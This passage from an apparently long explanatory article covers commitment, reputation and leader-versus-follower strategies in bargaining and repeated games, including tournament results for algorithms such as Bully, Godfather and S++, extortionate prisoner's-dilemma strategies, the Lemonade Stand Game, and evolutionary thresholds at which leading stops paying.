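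Dutta points out that this version is limited because an attempt is equally likely to succeed whether the demand is modest or outrageous. People also seem to make less extreme demands than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) ran an experiment in which one person proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. A responder who could commit beforehand to rejecting low offers had the same incentives as an ordinary proposer, but asked for less than proposers did. Only one side could commit in this case, so the result cannot show how often two committed people would clash.

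Repetition can restore moderate demands, at least in theory. In Pei's model, each division of the pie becomes the default for the next period. A player who stays flexible therefore risks losses beyond the current period, because the opponent may take everything and make that the new default. Committing to exactly half protects a player from this, so the first step of the earlier argument no longer applies. If players care enough about the future and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. The same game also has wasteful equilibria, so players still need to coordinate on a good one.

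The number of players matters too. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines groups whose members can vow to reject any offer below a chosen threshold. If agreement requires unanimity, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. Under any majority rule, even one that requires a large majority, every equilibrium is efficient. In a two-player game, each player effectively has a veto, as under unanimity.

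### Pretending to be stubborn

A player who isn't committed may still get much of the benefit of commitment if the other side thinks they might be. Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) assumes that each bargainer has some probability z of being stubborn, which means always demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. Otherwise the bargainer is rational and can pretend to be stubborn. A rational player who admits to being flexible soon has to concede, so each keeps pretending and hopes the other will concede first. Economists call this a war of attrition.

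Suppose both sides demand a share α of more than half, and both discount the future at a rate r. Giving in now secures 1 − α. Waiting costs r(1 − α) per unit of time, but the player gains 2α − 1 if the opponent gives in. Each player is willing to go on waiting only if the opponent concedes at the rate

λ = r(1 − α) / (2α − 1).

For a demand of 0.75 and a discount rate of 1% per round, λ is 0.5% per round. With two players, the dispute typically lasts about 100 rounds. Each player is willing to concede at the start, so each expects no more than 0.25, and the delay destroys slightly more than half the pie.

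As time passes without a concession, each side grows more convinced that the other really is stubborn. If one player in a hundred is stubborn, all the rational ones have given in by about round 920. Permanent deadlock requires two stubborn players to meet, which happens once in 10,000 matches. Most of the loss therefore comes from rational players imitating stubborn ones.

Differences between the players shorten the contest. Levin's (2006) lecture notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation*, give a formula for how often the weaker player must concede immediately. A player is weaker if it is more impatient, is less likely to be stubborn, or demands more. If one player demands 0.75 and the other 0.6, with everything else as before, the player demanding 0.75 concedes immediately 82% of the time. If only one player in 10,000 is stubborn, that rises to 97%.

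In this model, then, making a large demand is a poor way to appear stubborn. Abreu and Gul show that if there are stubborn players with a wide enough range of demands, delay disappears as stubborn players become rare, and the players divide the pie in inverse proportion to their impatience. Two equally patient players get half each, and a player twice as impatient as its opponent gets a third. This result depends on the range of demands. If stubborn players only ever demand 0.75, two equally patient players lose half the pie to delay, however rare stubbornness is.

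Laboratory experiments support part of this account. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, planted stubborn players in bargaining games and found that people imitated them. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, model real commitments that lapse at random times and find that these can also produce a war of attrition.

### Choosing when to move

Some of these conflicts would disappear if the players could settle who goes first. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) let firms choose when to act. In one version, each firm announces whether it will act early or late, and must keep to that date, before it chooses its output. If both firms pick the same date, they act simultaneously.

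It matters a great deal whether firms compete over quantities or prices. Suppose they compete over prices, and each firm's sales equal 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If two firms set prices simultaneously, they each charge 4 and earn 16. A leader would charge 6, and the follower would do best to undercut it at 5.

| Timing | Profits when firms set quantities | Profits when firms set prices |
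|---|---|---|
| Both early | 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| First firm early, second late | 18 / 9 | 18 / 25 |
| First firm late, second early | 9 / 18 | 25 / 18 |
| Both late | 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 |

When firms compete on quantity, each does better by acting early whatever its rival does, so both act early and earn 16. Competing to lead costs them nothing, because each can still choose its output knowing when the other will act.

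Moving early is riskier in Hamilton and Slutsky's second version, because a firm must irrevocably fix its output without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. In the sensible equilibria, one firm leads and the other waits, but either firm could be the leader. If each expects the other to wait and produces 6, they both earn nothing.

With prices, the follower earns more than the leader, and both earn more than they would by acting simultaneously. Each firm would therefore like the other to go first, so both may wait. Two leaders would not harm each other here. If both charge 6, each sells 4 units and earns 24. A firm that raises its price sends customers to its rival, whereas a firm that raises its output lowers the price its rival receives. Clashes between leaders are therefore a problem mainly in games where one leader's commitment hurts the other.

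Bargaining can also favour the second mover. In the standard model of alternating offers, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the pie, where δ is the value of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, that share is about 53%. Miettinen and Perea, in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both players commit to a share before each offer, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the cost shrinks and the horizon grows, the two players' shares swap, and the first proposer gets about 47%.

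### Committing to a mix of actions

A leader can announce the probabilities with which it will choose each action, rather than a single action. This protects it in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who announces one action is certain to lose. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a leader with this option gets at least as much as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, apart from special cases involving ties. This is because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy, perhaps adjusting the probabilities slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the intended response.

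In the game that Shoham and colleagues used to explain teaching, the row player gets 2 if both players simply respond to each other, and 3 if it commits to Up. It gets almost 3.67 if it commits to playing Down with a probability just under 2/3 and Up the rest of the time, because the column player's best response is still Right. The column player then gets about 0.67, hardly more than its security level.

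This guarantee is relative to the leader's own payoff in simultaneous play. The leader may not earn more than the follower, as the example of price-setting firms shows. The guarantee also assumes that the other player is free to respond. If the column player has instead committed to Left, the row player's mix earns about 1.67, less than the row player's security level of 2. The clash between two Bullies in the same game is worse, with payoffs of 1 and 0. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

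### Moving first in every round

Moving first in a round is a much weaker form of leadership than committing to a rule for the whole match. LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, asked whether equilibria of repeated games with simultaneous moves would remain equilibria if one player had to reveal its move first in every round. The second player could then react immediately, and might profit from a deviation that it couldn't have used before.

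The change makes no difference for strategies that never randomise, because the second player could already predict the first player's move from the earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, which is how Godfather plays the prisoner's dilemma, is one such strategy. The question is harder for strategies such as generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection at random, because a player who moves second can see whether it has been forgiven before choosing its own move.

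With two actions and one round of memory, LaPorte and colleagues show that it is enough to check four departures: always cooperating, always defecting, copying the first player's move, and doing the opposite. The first player's next move depends only on the current round, so once the second player has seen the current move, nothing earlier affects its decision. It therefore needs only one reply to cooperation and one to defection. All six main classes of symmetric equilibria with one round of memory pass this test.

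One of their examples also solves a problem with pairing two copies of Godfather++, which could stay one step apart for ever when they tried to take turns. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 3. The players take turns defecting and average about 4. If they make the same move by mistake, each then cooperates with probability 0.2 every round until their moves differ, which takes about three rounds on average. They then resume taking turns. Neither player can gain by deviating, even if it sees the other's random choice first.

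Equilibria in more complicated games can be less robust. LaPorte and colleagues give examples, some with longer memories and others with more than two actions, in which the player who moves second can profit by abandoning the equilibrium.

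## How have leader algorithms placed in tournaments?

Leader algorithms have finished anywhere from first to near the bottom in tournaments, depending on the games, the length of the matches and the other entrants. In a tournament, leaders also play each other, and these matches are the hardest for leaders. Experiments that only pair a leader with a follower leave them out.

### How a round robin ranks its entrants

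In a round robin, every algorithm plays every other algorithm and usually a copy of itself. The organisers rank the algorithms by their average payoff over all their matches.

In a small example tournament of chicken between the original Bully, the original Godfather and a follower, the follower gives way to Bully but cooperates with Godfather and other followers. If the matches are long enough that the opening rounds don't matter, the payoffs per round are as follows.

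| | Against Bully | Against Godfather | Against follower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.83 |
| Godfather | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Follower | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.50 |

Bully beats the follower by 3.5 to 1.5 but finishes last because its other two matches end in mutual defection. The follower finishes first, although it doesn't outscore its opponent in any match.

If five more followers of the same kind enter, the results of the existing matches stay the same, but Bully has six followers to exploit instead of one. It averages 2.88, ahead of the followers at 2.81 and Godfather at 2.75, and moves from last place to first. Leaving self-play out of the three-player tournament would also help Bully, lifting it from last place to a tie with the follower at 2.25.

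### Eight algorithms in random games

In 2014, Crandall ran a round robin with eight algorithms:

- Bully and Godfather, in the later versions that punish deviations;
- BR1, a follower that uses Crandall's version of fictitious play;
- M-Qubed, a reinforcement learner that had done best in the long run in several earlier studies;
- S++ and EEE++, which choose from a menu of leader and follower strategies as the match goes on;
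- Manipulator-Bully and Manipulator-Godfather, which follow a design by Powers and Shoham.

The two Manipulators play as Bully or Godfather for the first 150 rounds. If they then earn less than expected, they switch to BR1's method. After round 300, they switch permanently to their security strategy if their payoffs fall clearly below the security level.

Each algorithm played itself and the other seven in 50 randomly generated games with three actions per player. Every match lasted 50,000 rounds, and payoffs ranged from 0 to 1.

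Godfather and Manipulator-Godfather, which play identically at first, earned the most over the first 100 rounds. S++ and EEE++ were close behind, and only EEE++'s gap was statistically significant. The other four, including Bully, earned substantially less.

Godfather and Bully both work out their strategies before the match begins, which gave them an early advantage over the learners but doesn't explain why Bully did so much worse than Godfather. A likely reason is that half the entrants were leading in those rounds, two playing as Bully and two as Godfather. A greedy leader risks doing worse against other leaders than one that offers a fair deal. However, Crandall reports only averages over all eight pairings, so the results don't show how much Bully lost against other leaders.

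By round 1,000, S++ and EEE++ had moved ahead of the other six algorithms. Over the last 1,000 rounds of the match, M-Qubed did as well as both.

Crandall then repeated the tournament twice with algorithms that misjudged their partners' payoffs. The errors were random, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in one tournament and 0.30 in the other. Bully, Godfather and both Manipulators earned substantially less than before in both early and late rounds, while S++ and EEE++ earned only a little less.

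Leaders are vulnerable to such errors because they use the other player's payoffs to choose both their target and their punishments. Suppose a follower can guarantee itself 0.5, and a leader's target would give it 0.4. If the leader overestimates the 0.4 as 0.6, it will treat the target as a good offer. The follower has no reason to accept, and the leader will punish it for refusing. The Manipulators can switch to another stage when leading fails, but Crandall points out that they calculate only one leader strategy and try their stages in a fixed order. S++ and EEE++ keep evaluating many strategies.

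Rankings can also exaggerate differences in payoff. Algorithms tend to earn similar average payoffs in random games, and in an earlier comparison of 16 algorithms, the best and worst averages differed by only 0.07.

### Twenty-five algorithms in two-by-two games

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms on a much more systematic set of games, covering all 144 distinct two-by-two games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. The matches lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

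The comparison used six measures, three of which are especially useful for judging leaders: the round-robin average, the share of partners against which an algorithm earned more than any other entrant did, and a worst-case score based on the partner against which the algorithm did worst in relative terms. The table gives the ranks of six algorithms for the three match lengths in order, with 1 as the best.

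| Algorithm | Round-robin average | Best choice against most partners | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Bully | 3 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 7 / 13 / 20 |
| Manipulator | 3 / 2 / 3 | 4 / 3 / 8 | 5 / 2 / 4 |
| Fictitious play | 2 / 8 / 14 | 1 / 6 / 10 | 2 / 8 / 16 |
| Manipulator-Godfather | 11 / 11 / 21 | 12 / 12 / 19 | 12 / 11 / 19 |
| Godfather | 11 / 14 / 22 | 11 / 15 / 20 | 11 / 16 / 23 |

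Bully's average improved with longer matches, and in the longest it tied for first place with S++. In those matches it was also the best choice against more partners than any other algorithm. One likely reason is that some learners need thousands of rounds to learn that giving way to Bully is their best response. Once they do, Bully benefits for the rest of the match.

Followers had mixed results. Fictitious play fell from 2nd place in the shortest matches to 14th in the longest, but MBRL-2, which also learns a model of its partner, rose from 14th to 5th.

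Bully's average rank improved, but its worst-case rank fell from 7th to 20th. The rankings don't show which partner caused the drop. Another leader is a plausible cause, since a Bully stuck in a clash at round 100 will still be stuck at round 50,000, while a learner that starts badly can recover over a long match.

The comparison with Manipulator supports this explanation. One of the two 2014 versions of Manipulator opened as Bully, and this one presumably does too, since the table lists the Godfather version separately. Manipulator tied with Bully on average payoff in the two shorter match lengths and finished two places lower in the longest. But its worst-case rank in the longest matches was 4th, 16 places above Bully's. Being able to give way therefore seems to have reduced its average payoff only slightly, while protecting it from the worst results.

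Godfather did much worse than Bully. Crandall and colleagues put it in a group of strategies that work well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across all two-by-two games. They attribute the group's poor results in long matches to its failure to adapt. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) similarly criticizes tit-for-tat as inflexible, and proposes a player that values a partner's payoff only as far as it believes the partner is cooperating in the same way.

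Inflexibility can't be the whole explanation, because Bully is inflexible too and came joint first. Being able to switch strategy also helped Manipulator-Godfather only a little, as it finished 21st in the longest matches, one place above Godfather. Godfather's choice of target may matter more, because it settles for a fair outcome with followers that would have accepted much less. Its threats may also have failed against learners with too little memory, such as Littman and Stone's Q0.

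Godfather's poor showing is compatible with its early lead in 2014, because the two comparisons used different games and opponents. The later comparison also used a forgiving version of Godfather, called generalised generous tit-for-tat. Half the entrants began as leaders in 2014, but only four of the 25 did in the later comparison: Bully, Godfather and the two Manipulators. Of these, only Bully and Godfather kept leading whatever happened.

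In some matches in the comparison, both players tried to lead for a while. When two copies of S++ played chicken, each first tried to bully the other, then moved to fair cooperation when this failed. S++ learned to give way to Bully. Bully's high average therefore depends partly on opponents that can lead but stop when leading doesn't benefit them.

### Winning matches but losing the tournament

A leader can beat every partner and still have a low average score. The clearest examples are the extortionate strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. They found that some strategies for the prisoner's dilemma can fix a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that these strategies need to remember only the previous round.

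An extortionate strategy uses this power to make sure that it never earns less than its partner and can earn more. With the payoffs used so far, where mutual defection pays 1, it enforces the rule

own payoff − 1 = χ × (partner's payoff − 1).

The extortion factor is χ. At χ = 1, the two players earn the same and the strategy amounts to tit-for-tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes. At χ = 2, the extortioner gains twice as much as its partner.

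One strategy with χ = 2 chooses its next move as follows:

- after mutual cooperation, it cooperates with probability 8/9;
- after cooperating alone, it cooperates with probability 1/2;
- after defecting alone, it cooperates with probability 1/3;
- after mutual defection, it always defects.

Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in three quarters of rounds. It averages 3.5 points per round, and the partner averages 2.25. The partner can't get more than 2.25 by playing differently, so a follower with enough memory should learn to cooperate all the time. The extortioner is therefore a leader that gets the larger share of the points.

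Two such extortioners are each designed to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing. They soon defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again. The same happens between the extortioner and tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat enforces equal gains. A long round robin among the extortioner, tit-for-tat and a player who always cooperates would give the following results.

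| | Against extortioner | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Average | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.83 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 2.25 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 0 |

The extortioner never loses a match and is the only player to win one, but it has the lowest average. The player that always cooperates comes first here, though it would do much worse against many defectors.

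The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered strategies of Press and Dyson's type in a prisoner's dilemma tournament in 2012. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives one defection in three with the payoffs above, came second in average score but only 18th in matches won, according to *Overview of strategies*, part of the documentation for Axelrod, a software library that runs such tournaments.

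Generous tit-for-tat can hardly ever outscore its opponent in a match. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn different amounts only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its opponent cooperates and sometimes cooperates after its opponent defects, so over a long match it cooperates at least as often as its opponent and can't earn more. It earns a high average score because many of its matches settle into mutual cooperation.

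Later tournaments have been much larger. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2019) reports one with 204 strategies and a method for measuring how extortionate each one is. It counts how often a strategy cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then calculates how far those rates are from those of the nearest extortionate strategy. The method works whatever the length of a strategy's memory, so it can detect extortion that the strategy's designer never intended.

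How much an extortioner earns also depends on whether its partners behave like followers. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous partners. Many people refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, giving up some of their own payoff to reduce the extortioner's by more.

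Other experiments had the opposite result. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the match was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People who see their opponent as a machine may have less reason to punish it for being unfair, and a long match gives them time to learn that cooperating earns them more.

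### Staying put or following in the Lemonade Stand Game

Leading can also be an advantage in games where one player's gain is always another's loss, provided there are more than two players. In the Lemonade Stand Game, three players simultaneously place their stands each day for 100 days, choosing from twelve spots arranged around an island like the numbers on a clock. A player earns the distance to its nearest neighbour in each direction, so stands at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock earn 8, 7 and 9. If two players choose the same spot, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three do, each gets 8, so the total is 24 in every case.

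Two players do well by setting up opposite each other, because they then share 18 while the third gets 6 wherever it goes. The players can't talk, so they have to find a partner through their moves. A player can stay put and wait for someone to move opposite, or find a player who is staying put and move opposite them. Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, call these strategies "lead" and "follow", taking the idea from Littman and Stone.

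Before the first Lemonade Stand Game competition in 2009, its organiser, Martin Zinkevich, ran a trial in which a program that never moved beat a variety of sophisticated AI programs. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) reports that the entrants knew this when they designed their programs.

The rules give a leader a reason not to want another leader in the game. Suppose two leaders stay at 12 and 3 o'clock. The third player earns 9 from any spot in the wider gap between them, so it can choose which leader to help. If it sets up at 6 o'clock, the leader at 12 gets 9 and the leader at 3 gets 6. If it sets up at 9 o'clock, the leader at 12 gets 6 and the leader at 3 gets 9.

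Two leaders do even worse if they are close together, because the third player earns the full width of the larger gap. If the leaders pick their spots at random, the third player can average 9 a day, leaving an average of 7.5 for each leader. Two leaders avoid this loss only if they happen to start opposite each other. A single leader with a follower on the opposite side can expect about 9. If both other players move to that opposite spot, the leader gets 12.

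If all three players stay put, they average 8 a day, but each player's earnings for the whole game depend on the luck of the first day. With stands at 12, 1 and 2 o'clock, the player in the middle earns 2 a day and the others earn 11 each. Unlike in chicken, a clash between leaders doesn't reduce the group's total, because whatever a badly placed leader loses goes to the other players.

The best entrants in the 2009 competition could both lead and follow. The winner, EA² from the University of Southampton and Imperial College London, measured how closely each opponent resembled a perfect leader or a perfect follower, then chose the partnership that seemed most likely to work. RL3, from Rutgers University, tied for second with Yahoo's entry. RL3 chose between partnerships according to how well each had scored in the past.

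Munoz de Cote and colleagues later reran the tournament with a new program of their own, TeamUP, which also learns how opponents react to its choice of role. They left out one of the original entrants, from Brown University, because it would have taken weeks to run. An equal share of the total is 8 a day, and the top four averages were:

| Program | Average per day |
|---|---|
| TeamUP | 8.58 |
| EA² | 8.46 |
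| RL3 | 8.43 |
| Yahoo's entry | 8.41 |

TeamUP often won by leading. EA² and RL3 consistently followed it, and in the examples Munoz de Cote and colleagues examined, TeamUP was in a favourable partnership in 85–95% of rounds. The result is less impressive than a win in the original competition would have been, because TeamUP's designers already knew how the other programs had performed. The margins were also small, as Yahoo's entry behaved much like a pure leader or follower yet came within 0.2 of TeamUP.

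Partnerships became more common in the second competition. If players chose at random, two stands would be opposite each other in about 23% of rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues found that this happened in 68% of rounds in 2009 and 97% in 2010. They also found that the rankings stayed the same when they ignored payoffs from rounds without such a pair. By 2010, programs written by different teams could nearly always settle on partners, and they differed mostly in how much they earned from the partnerships.

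### What a high average rank measures

A round-robin average measures how well an algorithm does when every entrant is equally likely to be its partner. Bully's joint first place in the longest two-by-two matches is good evidence that a stubborn leader can profit from a varied group of learners, given enough time. It is much weaker evidence about how leaders do against each other, because those matches contribute so little to the average. In chicken, for example, Bully earns 2.5 fewer points per round against a copy of itself than against a follower that gives way, but in a field of 25 it plays that match only once, so its average falls by 0.1.

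This weighting would mislead someone choosing an algorithm for real use. If many people picked Bully because of its high rank, each Bully would meet copies of itself far more often than once in 25 matches. Crandall and colleagues used three of their measures to test how algorithms would cope with a changing population. Two of these were elimination tournaments. In the longest matches, Bully came first in one tournament and fifth in the other, and in the shortest it came sixth in both. S++ never finished below second in either tournament.

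## In which populations does leading pay more than following?

In games such as chicken, where two leaders clash, leading pays more than following only while leaders are fairly rare, because each new leader makes leaders more likely to meet each other. A formula gives the share of leaders at which the advantage disappears. Economists and biologists have studied similar questions in evolving populations, and their results support the formula in some cases and show its limits in others.

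### The choice of role as a game

Suppose every player chooses to be a leader or a follower, then plays long matches against random partners from the same population. Four payoffs per round matter:

- LL is what a leader earns against another leader.
- LF is what a leader earns against a follower.
- FL is what a follower earns against a leader.
- FF is what a follower earns against another follower.

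If a share p of the population leads, a leader averages p × LL + (1 − p) × LF, and a follower averages p × FL + (1 − p) × FF. Against a follower, a player gains LF − FF by leading instead of following. Against a leader, it loses FL − LL. If both of these differences are positive, leading pays more exactly when

p < (LF − FF) / ((LF − FF) + (FL − LL)).

In chicken, the original Bully earns 1 against a copy of itself and 3.5 against a follower, which earns 1.5. Two followers, both memoryless Q-learners, average about 2.5. Leading therefore earns 1 more than following against a follower and 0.5 less against a Bully, so Bullies do better than followers until they make up 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the population. The threshold is this high because a Bully that clashes with another earns only half a point less than it would by giving way.

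When followers do well with each other, leading pays more than following only if leaders are a smaller share of the population. In Littman and Stone's experiments, learners with one step of memory averaged 2.87 against each other, which reduces the gain from leading to 0.63 and the threshold to about 0.56. The learners' random moves also slightly lower both sides' payoffs in matches with Bully, which brings the threshold down to about 0.52.

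In battle of the sexes, two Bullies get 0 each, while a Bully playing a follower gets 3 and the follower gets 1. Two followers average 2 each if they always meet and each is equally likely to get its favourite place. Compared with following, leading then gains 1 against a follower and loses 1 against a Bully, so leading scores more as long as leaders are less than half the population. If followers missed each other half the time, they would average 1 each, and the threshold would rise to two thirds.

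### Where the shares settle

Replicator dynamics describe what happens if types that earn more than average become more common. With two roles, the share of leaders changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (leader's average − follower's average).

For chicken with memoryless followers, the leaders' share p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 1.5p). When 10% of players lead, leaders average a payoff of 3.25 and followers 2.4, so leading spreads. When 90% lead, leaders average 1.25 and followers 1.6, so leading declines. From any starting mix of leaders and followers, the population settles at two-thirds leaders.

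At the settled mix, everyone earns 1.83 a round, compared with 2.5 in a population of followers. No single player can gain by switching roles, because both roles pay the same. A Bully and a follower earn 5 points between them, the same as two followers, so the Bully's gain comes entirely from the follower. Two Bullies earn only 2 between them, and four in nine matches at the settled mix are between two Bullies. If p is the share of Bullies, the average payoff is 2.5 − 1.5p², which falls as that share rises.

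The table applies the formula to five games from earlier sections. For the firms, it assumes that two followers settle on the outcome they would reach by choosing simultaneously.

| Game | LL / LF / FL / FF | Leading pays more below this share of leaders | Average payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 / 3.5 / 1.5 / 2.5 | 67% | 1.83 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0 / 3 / 1 / 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
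| Two firms setting quantities | 0 / 18 / 9 / 16 | 18% | 14.7 |
| Two firms setting prices | 24 / 18 / 25 / 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Assurance | 3 / 3 / 3 / about 1.5 | 100% | 3 |

Leaders make a population poorer only if a follower earns less from a leader than from another follower. This is true in the first three games, so the settled population earns less than a population of followers would. When firms set prices, a follower earns 25 from a leader and 16 from another follower. The settled mix therefore earns 22, compared with 16 for a population of followers, although its share of leaders is the same as in chicken.

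In the assurance game, leading pays more than following whatever share of the population leads. A Bully gets 3 from followers and other Bullies alike, while Littman and Stone's learners averaged only 1.4 to 1.9 with each other because they often settled on mutual defection. Leading therefore spreads until everyone leads and earns 3.

### Adding a leader that offers a fair deal

Adding Godfather to the population changes the calculation in chicken. If followers remember their own last action, the payoffs are the same as in the small example tournament in the previous section, except that two followers average 2.87 instead of 3.

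Bully earns half a point more than Godfather against a follower, two points less against a Godfather, and the same against a Bully. Bully therefore outscores Godfather only if followers outnumber Godfathers by more than four to one, however many Bullies there are. With the payoffs that Littman and Stone measured against these followers, 3.37 for Bully and 2.95 for Godfather, the ratio has to be nearly five to one.

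Under replicator dynamics, this population can end up in either of two states. In one, everyone is a Godfather and earns 3. A Bully that enters gets only 1. A follower that enters gets 3 from each Godfather, but two followers that meet earn slightly less than Godfathers would. In the other state, 56% are Bullies, 44% are followers, and everyone earns about 2.1. A Godfather that enters would get only about 1.9, because punishing the Bullies lowers its own payoff.

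The outcome depends on the population's starting mix. Godfathers take over if all three types start with equal shares, but they die out if the population starts with 85% followers, 10% Bullies and 5% Godfathers.

The all-Godfather state would be fragile if followers cooperated perfectly with each other, because they would then earn as much as Godfathers when there were no Bullies. Followers could become more common by chance, and once they made up more than 80% of the population, Bullies could invade.

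### Why a population of learners attracts leaders

These calculations depend on particular games and learners. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proves a more general result about "uncoupled" learning rules, which use a player's own payoffs and the moves it observes but not the other player's payoffs. Fictitious play and Q-learning are uncoupled.

Some uncoupled rules always reach an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, if one exists. Under one simple rule, a player chooses actions at random until the same pair of actions has come up twice in a row and the player's own action is a best response, then repeats that action. If both players use this rule, they stop changing actions only at an equilibrium.

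Schipper uses a simplified game in which two firms set quantities to show why no one would want to keep using such a rule. The row firm's profit is listed first.

| | Column firm produces little | Column firm produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Row firm produces a normal amount | 16 / 12 | 13 / 13 |
| Row firm produces a lot | 15 / 7 | 9 / 6 |

The row firm earns more from normal output whatever its rival does, so two learners end up earning 13 each. If the row firm's profits changed so that high output earned it 17 or 14, and the column firm's profits stayed the same, high output would become the row firm's better choice. Learners would then end up with the row firm producing a lot and the column firm producing little, which is its best response to high output.

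The column firm's profits are the same in both games, and its rule ignores the row firm's profits, so it can tell the games apart only by how the row firm behaves. In the first game, the row firm can act as if it were in the second. The column firm then learns to produce little, which raises the row firm's profit from 13 to 15 and lowers the column firm's from 13 to 7.

The theorem is that, when payoffs are averaged over all games, no uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium in every game is a best response to itself. A player facing such a rule can always secure at least a Stackelberg leader's average payoff, which is more than it would get by learning too. The result still holds if the players face only two-by-two games or discount the future slightly.

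Schipper also interprets the theorem in evolutionary terms. Suppose a large population uses one of these learning rules, and random pairs play long matches of random games. A few players that teach would earn more than the learners, so the learning rule isn't evolutionarily stable. In the threshold formula, LF is greater than FF on average, so leaders earn more than followers when almost everyone follows.

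The theorem doesn't show how far leading will spread, because Schipper doesn't work out what happens when two teachers meet. The example with two firms can fill this gap. When two Bullies meet, the one in the row seat produces a lot and the one in the column seat produces a normal amount. They earn 9 and 6, below their security levels of 13 and 7. If players are equally likely to take either seat, a leader earns an average of 7.5 against another leader (LL) and 14 against a follower (LF), while a follower earns 10 against a leader (FL) and 13 against another follower (FF). Leading then pays more than following only while fewer than two in seven players (about 29%) lead. So leaders can spread among learners in this game, but to a smaller share of the population than in chicken.

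Schipper shows that learners get little protection from a leader not knowing their payoffs if they remember only a limited number of rounds and their rule doesn't change over time. A leader with a longer memory can behave as if it had one set of preferences, see what behaviour the learner settles into, and then try another set. Once it has tried enough sets, it adopts the one that gave it the highest payoff.

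A leader may also do better than Bully by varying its play. An earlier version of *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) describes an experiment in which people competed against a computer that always chose the best response to their last move. One person repeated a cycle of four outputs and earned more than a Stackelberg leader would have.

The theorem has exceptions in common-interest games, where one outcome gives both players their highest payoff. An uncoupled rule can choose actions at random until the same pair of actions has given it that payoff twice in a row, then repeat its action. Nobody gains by trying to lead a player that uses this rule. Assurance is a common-interest game, and two players using the rule would reach mutual cooperation in about 20 rounds on average, then earn 3 without a leader. The unlimited advantage of leading in assurance therefore comes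 from the weakness of Littman and Stone's Q-learners and would disappear with better followers.

A rule that uses both players' payoffs can also be an exception to the theorem. It could calculate an equilibrium and play its own part whatever the other player does, so it can't be led. But in chicken this works only if both players calculate the same equilibrium, so that one gives way. If each calculates the equilibrium that favours itself, neither gives way, as with two Bullies.

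### Extortioners in evolving populations

Extortionate strategies are another test of the formula because their payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are known exactly. For extortioners with a factor of 2 among players who always cooperate, LL = 1, LF = 3.5, FL = 2.25 and FF = 3. The formula predicts that extortioners score higher than players who always cooperate until extortioners make up two sevenths (about 29%) of the population.

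Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found a stable balance of the same kind. They studied a version of the game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. Extortioners with factor χ and unconditional cooperators can coexist in the proportions

c(χ − 1) : (b + c),

which is exactly what the threshold formula gives. If b is 3 and c is 1, extortioners with a factor of 2 settle at 20% of the population, and everyone earns 1.83. Extortioners with a factor of 10 settle at 69%, and everyone earns only 0.79. A population of cooperators would earn 2. Greedier leaders can therefore become more common even though they leave everyone poorer, themselves included.

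This balance lasts only until another strategy appears. Hilbe and colleagues show that tit-for-tat, unconditional defectors and a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift can each invade it. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move went well and changes it otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates whenever both players have just made the same move. Two copies can recover from a mistake by defecting together once and then cooperating again.

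Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners were never the most common strategy in a large population, but could help cooperation start. In a population of defectors, an extortioner earns the same as everyone else, so extortioners can become common by chance. Win-stay-lose-shift can then replace them.

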